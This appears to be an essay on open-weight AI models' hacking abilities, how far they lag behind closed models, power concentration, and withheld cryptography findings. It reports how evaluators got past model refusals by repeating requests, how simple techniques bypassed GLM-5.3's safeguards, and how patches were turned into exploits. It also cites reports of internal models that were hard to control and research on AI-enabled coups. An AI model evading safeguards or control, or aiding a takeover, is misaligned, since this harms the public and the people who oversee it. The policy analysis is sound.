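The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking.

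AISI treated the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack the skill to break into the next machine, or may lose track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek's model refused some tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

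A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open model that matched the best closed models of February could therefore be only a few months behind and still be much weaker.

Kimi K3 was in roughly this position when AISI and CAISI tested it together. CAISI (2026) reported that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself if somebody first gave it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a harder test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks.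 Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41.

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's report

The next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, announced it on 14 August. The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one test of finding known flaws.

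Z.ai gave selected security partners access for two weeks before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying a release of weights for safety reasons. The approach resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but OpenAI waited nine months with a far less dangerous model. Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn a few companies, but probably not enough for them to repair much.

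By then, open weights were a difficult subject for OpenAI. On 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI signed the industry letter, Brockman publicly warned about open models whose hacking skills matched or nearly matched those of the best, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. Mythos Preview had been the first model able to do this, and Anthropic had released it only to trusted defenders. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased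 what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that it could also benefit defenders.

Anthropic was judging a competitor, and the comparison of safeguards made its own product look good. But other organisations also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In an assessment on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

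It did less well on longer operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading models were ahead. AISI had seen the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which lagged further on whole networks than on short tasks.

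In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined several tests into an index for the research group Epoch AI and estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the estimates may differ partly because they used different tests and counted from different dates. If an open model is four months behind at release, the gap will be six months two months later unless a better open model appears.

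In early October, Nathan Lambert, who had defended open models for years, pointed out that after more than a month nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. In April, he had conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the danger from hacking was more real than the hypothetical risks people had attributed to GPT-4. The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers don't announce which model they use and Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

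### What defenders can do with the lag

AISI described the lag as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this reason. Its partners in Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, which Fasano and colleagues presented as a head start over attackers.

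But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until programmers have written a fix and users have installed it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the installation step in Firefox. Mozilla publishes the fixed code before the update reaches Firefox's users, who number about 200 million. GLM-5.3 could work out the original flaw from the fix and build an attack using about $1,000 worth of computing. Ament and colleagues used it to compromise six recent Firefox releases. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal passwords.

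An attacker who can learn about a flaw from its published repair doesn't need a model that can find the flaw unaided. The months of head start that a closed model gives its partners may therefore be lost in the days or weeks between a repair's publication and its installation, as people feared during the PHP emergency in October. Software makers can reduce this danger by delivering repairs sooner after publishing them, but they have much less control over hospitals and factories that can't switch off their machines to install updates.

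The closed laboratories also choose which defenders get the preparation time. An ordinary company's security team may get nothing from Project Glasswing except safer software later, and GLM-5.3 could be the first strong tool it can use freely. Defenders who rely on a closed model can also have it taken offline, which nobody can do to a model they have downloaded. According to Resilient Cyber, a US government order earlier in 2026 took closed American models offline for about 18 days after a report that people could turn them into unrestricted hacking tools.

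The usefulness of the lag therefore depends on the kind of attack. Four to seven months is a long time for a browser maker that can update every user within days. It helps a power company with 20-year-old equipment much less, and in Amodei's biological example it covers only a small part of the work. AISI tested only cybersecurity and warned that the lag can't be assumed to be the same in other fields.

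The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned in June that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) took this to mean that the alliance no longer believed anyone could confine AI's cyber abilities to benign users. If so, governments need to spend more on defences whether or not they restrict models.

### Whom open weights make more powerful

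Openness was much more likely to distribute power in 2026 than in 2015, because by then people could download finished models as well as papers and code.

Few individuals can run the largest of these models themselves. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Even when heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as the smaller gpt-oss model. A university department or a medium-sized company can afford a suitable machine, but most households won't buy one.

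Many people will instead pay a company to run an open model for them, which is cheap. A single long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Cloutier and colleagues reported that the hosting company Fireworks processed twice as much text a day in August as OpenAI's paid service for developers had in March. These customers have no more control over the model than ChatGPT's users do, but they can switch to another host for the same model if the company raises its prices or bans something they need.

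Companies gain more from open models than individuals do, because more companies can afford their own servers and so don't depend on a host. Open models also limit what the leading laboratories can charge. Musk and Altman did not mention this effect in 2015, but it may be one of the more important ones, because a laboratory that earns less has less to spend on its next model.

Computing power is much more concentrated than models are. Bostrom had expected it to matter more once everyone had the same algorithms, and the same reasoning applies to weights. If two organisations have identical copies of GLM-5.3, the one with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power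 for its computers. Colossus 2 belongs to Musk's AI company and has enough power for several hundred thousand leading chips.

The leading laboratories also have models that nobody else can use. On 24 November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

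The gap of four to seven months therefore understates the laboratories' real lead, because it compares open models only with the best public ones. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself can use it for research, including work on the next model, while everyone else works with something weaker. This is close to the situation Musk feared, and releasing older models will not end it. The laboratories may have good safety reasons for withholding their best models, but doing so still concentrates power.

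Research on how AI might concentrate power has become more specific. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could seize a state. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their work could be loyal to one person, openly or secretly, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is good at planning a takeover. The paper recommends that developers share strong capabilities with several independent groups that can check one another. This is again the argument for distributing power, but it doesn't require giving everyone the weights, since a legislature, a court or a rival company could have access without a criminal getting it.

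*Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues, supports a similar distinction. It separates four things people mean by the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about it. Open weights do the first two fairly well, but they do much less to share the profits or give the public a say in what the leading laboratories build next.

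States also benefit from open weights, especially those without a leading laboratory. A government that downloads GLM-5.3 can keep using it even if Washington or Beijing objects. Resilient Cyber argued that the 18-day shutdown gave America's allies a concrete reason to doubt whether they should depend on American AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and distract from repairing vulnerable systems.

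Amodei would accept some of this concentration. His chip controls are meant to keep China behind, which would leave the most powerful AI under the control of companies and officials in the United States. This is nearly the opposite of what Musk and Altman proposed to Levy, though it may reassure people who trust those institutions more than China's. Open weights would not solve Amodei's problem either, because a government can download everyone else's models and keep its own best one secret.

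So far, open weights have mostly spread power among companies that can host or adapt models, and to some extent among states. They have given individuals more choice of supplier, and those who can afford the hardware can run their own copy independently. They have done little to reduce the advantage of the few organisations with the most chips and the strongest unreleased models.

### The withheld cryptography results

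A related dispute over research findings arose in early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

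The companies replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) says that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The lag estimates indirectly support her. Nobody has measured how far open models trail in cryptography, but if the gap is similar to the one in hacking, people outside these companies could find the same weaknesses within a year.

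This case resembles the 2015 debate more than the dispute over Kimi K3 does, because it concerns whether to publish an idea. A cipher that is safe only because few people know how to break it fails Kerckhoffs's rule. Keeping the attack secret for a while can still be sensible, because banks, governments and equipment makers may need years to replace a broken cipher everywhere. Delaying publication won't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and can decrypt later.

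Secrecy also gives the few people who know about a weakness an advantage over everyone else. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it has reasons both to repair a weak cipher and to keep quiet about it. Responsible disclosure suits this problem better than it suited GPT-2, because cryptographers can design replacements and software companies can distribute them, but only after someone tells them which methods have failed.
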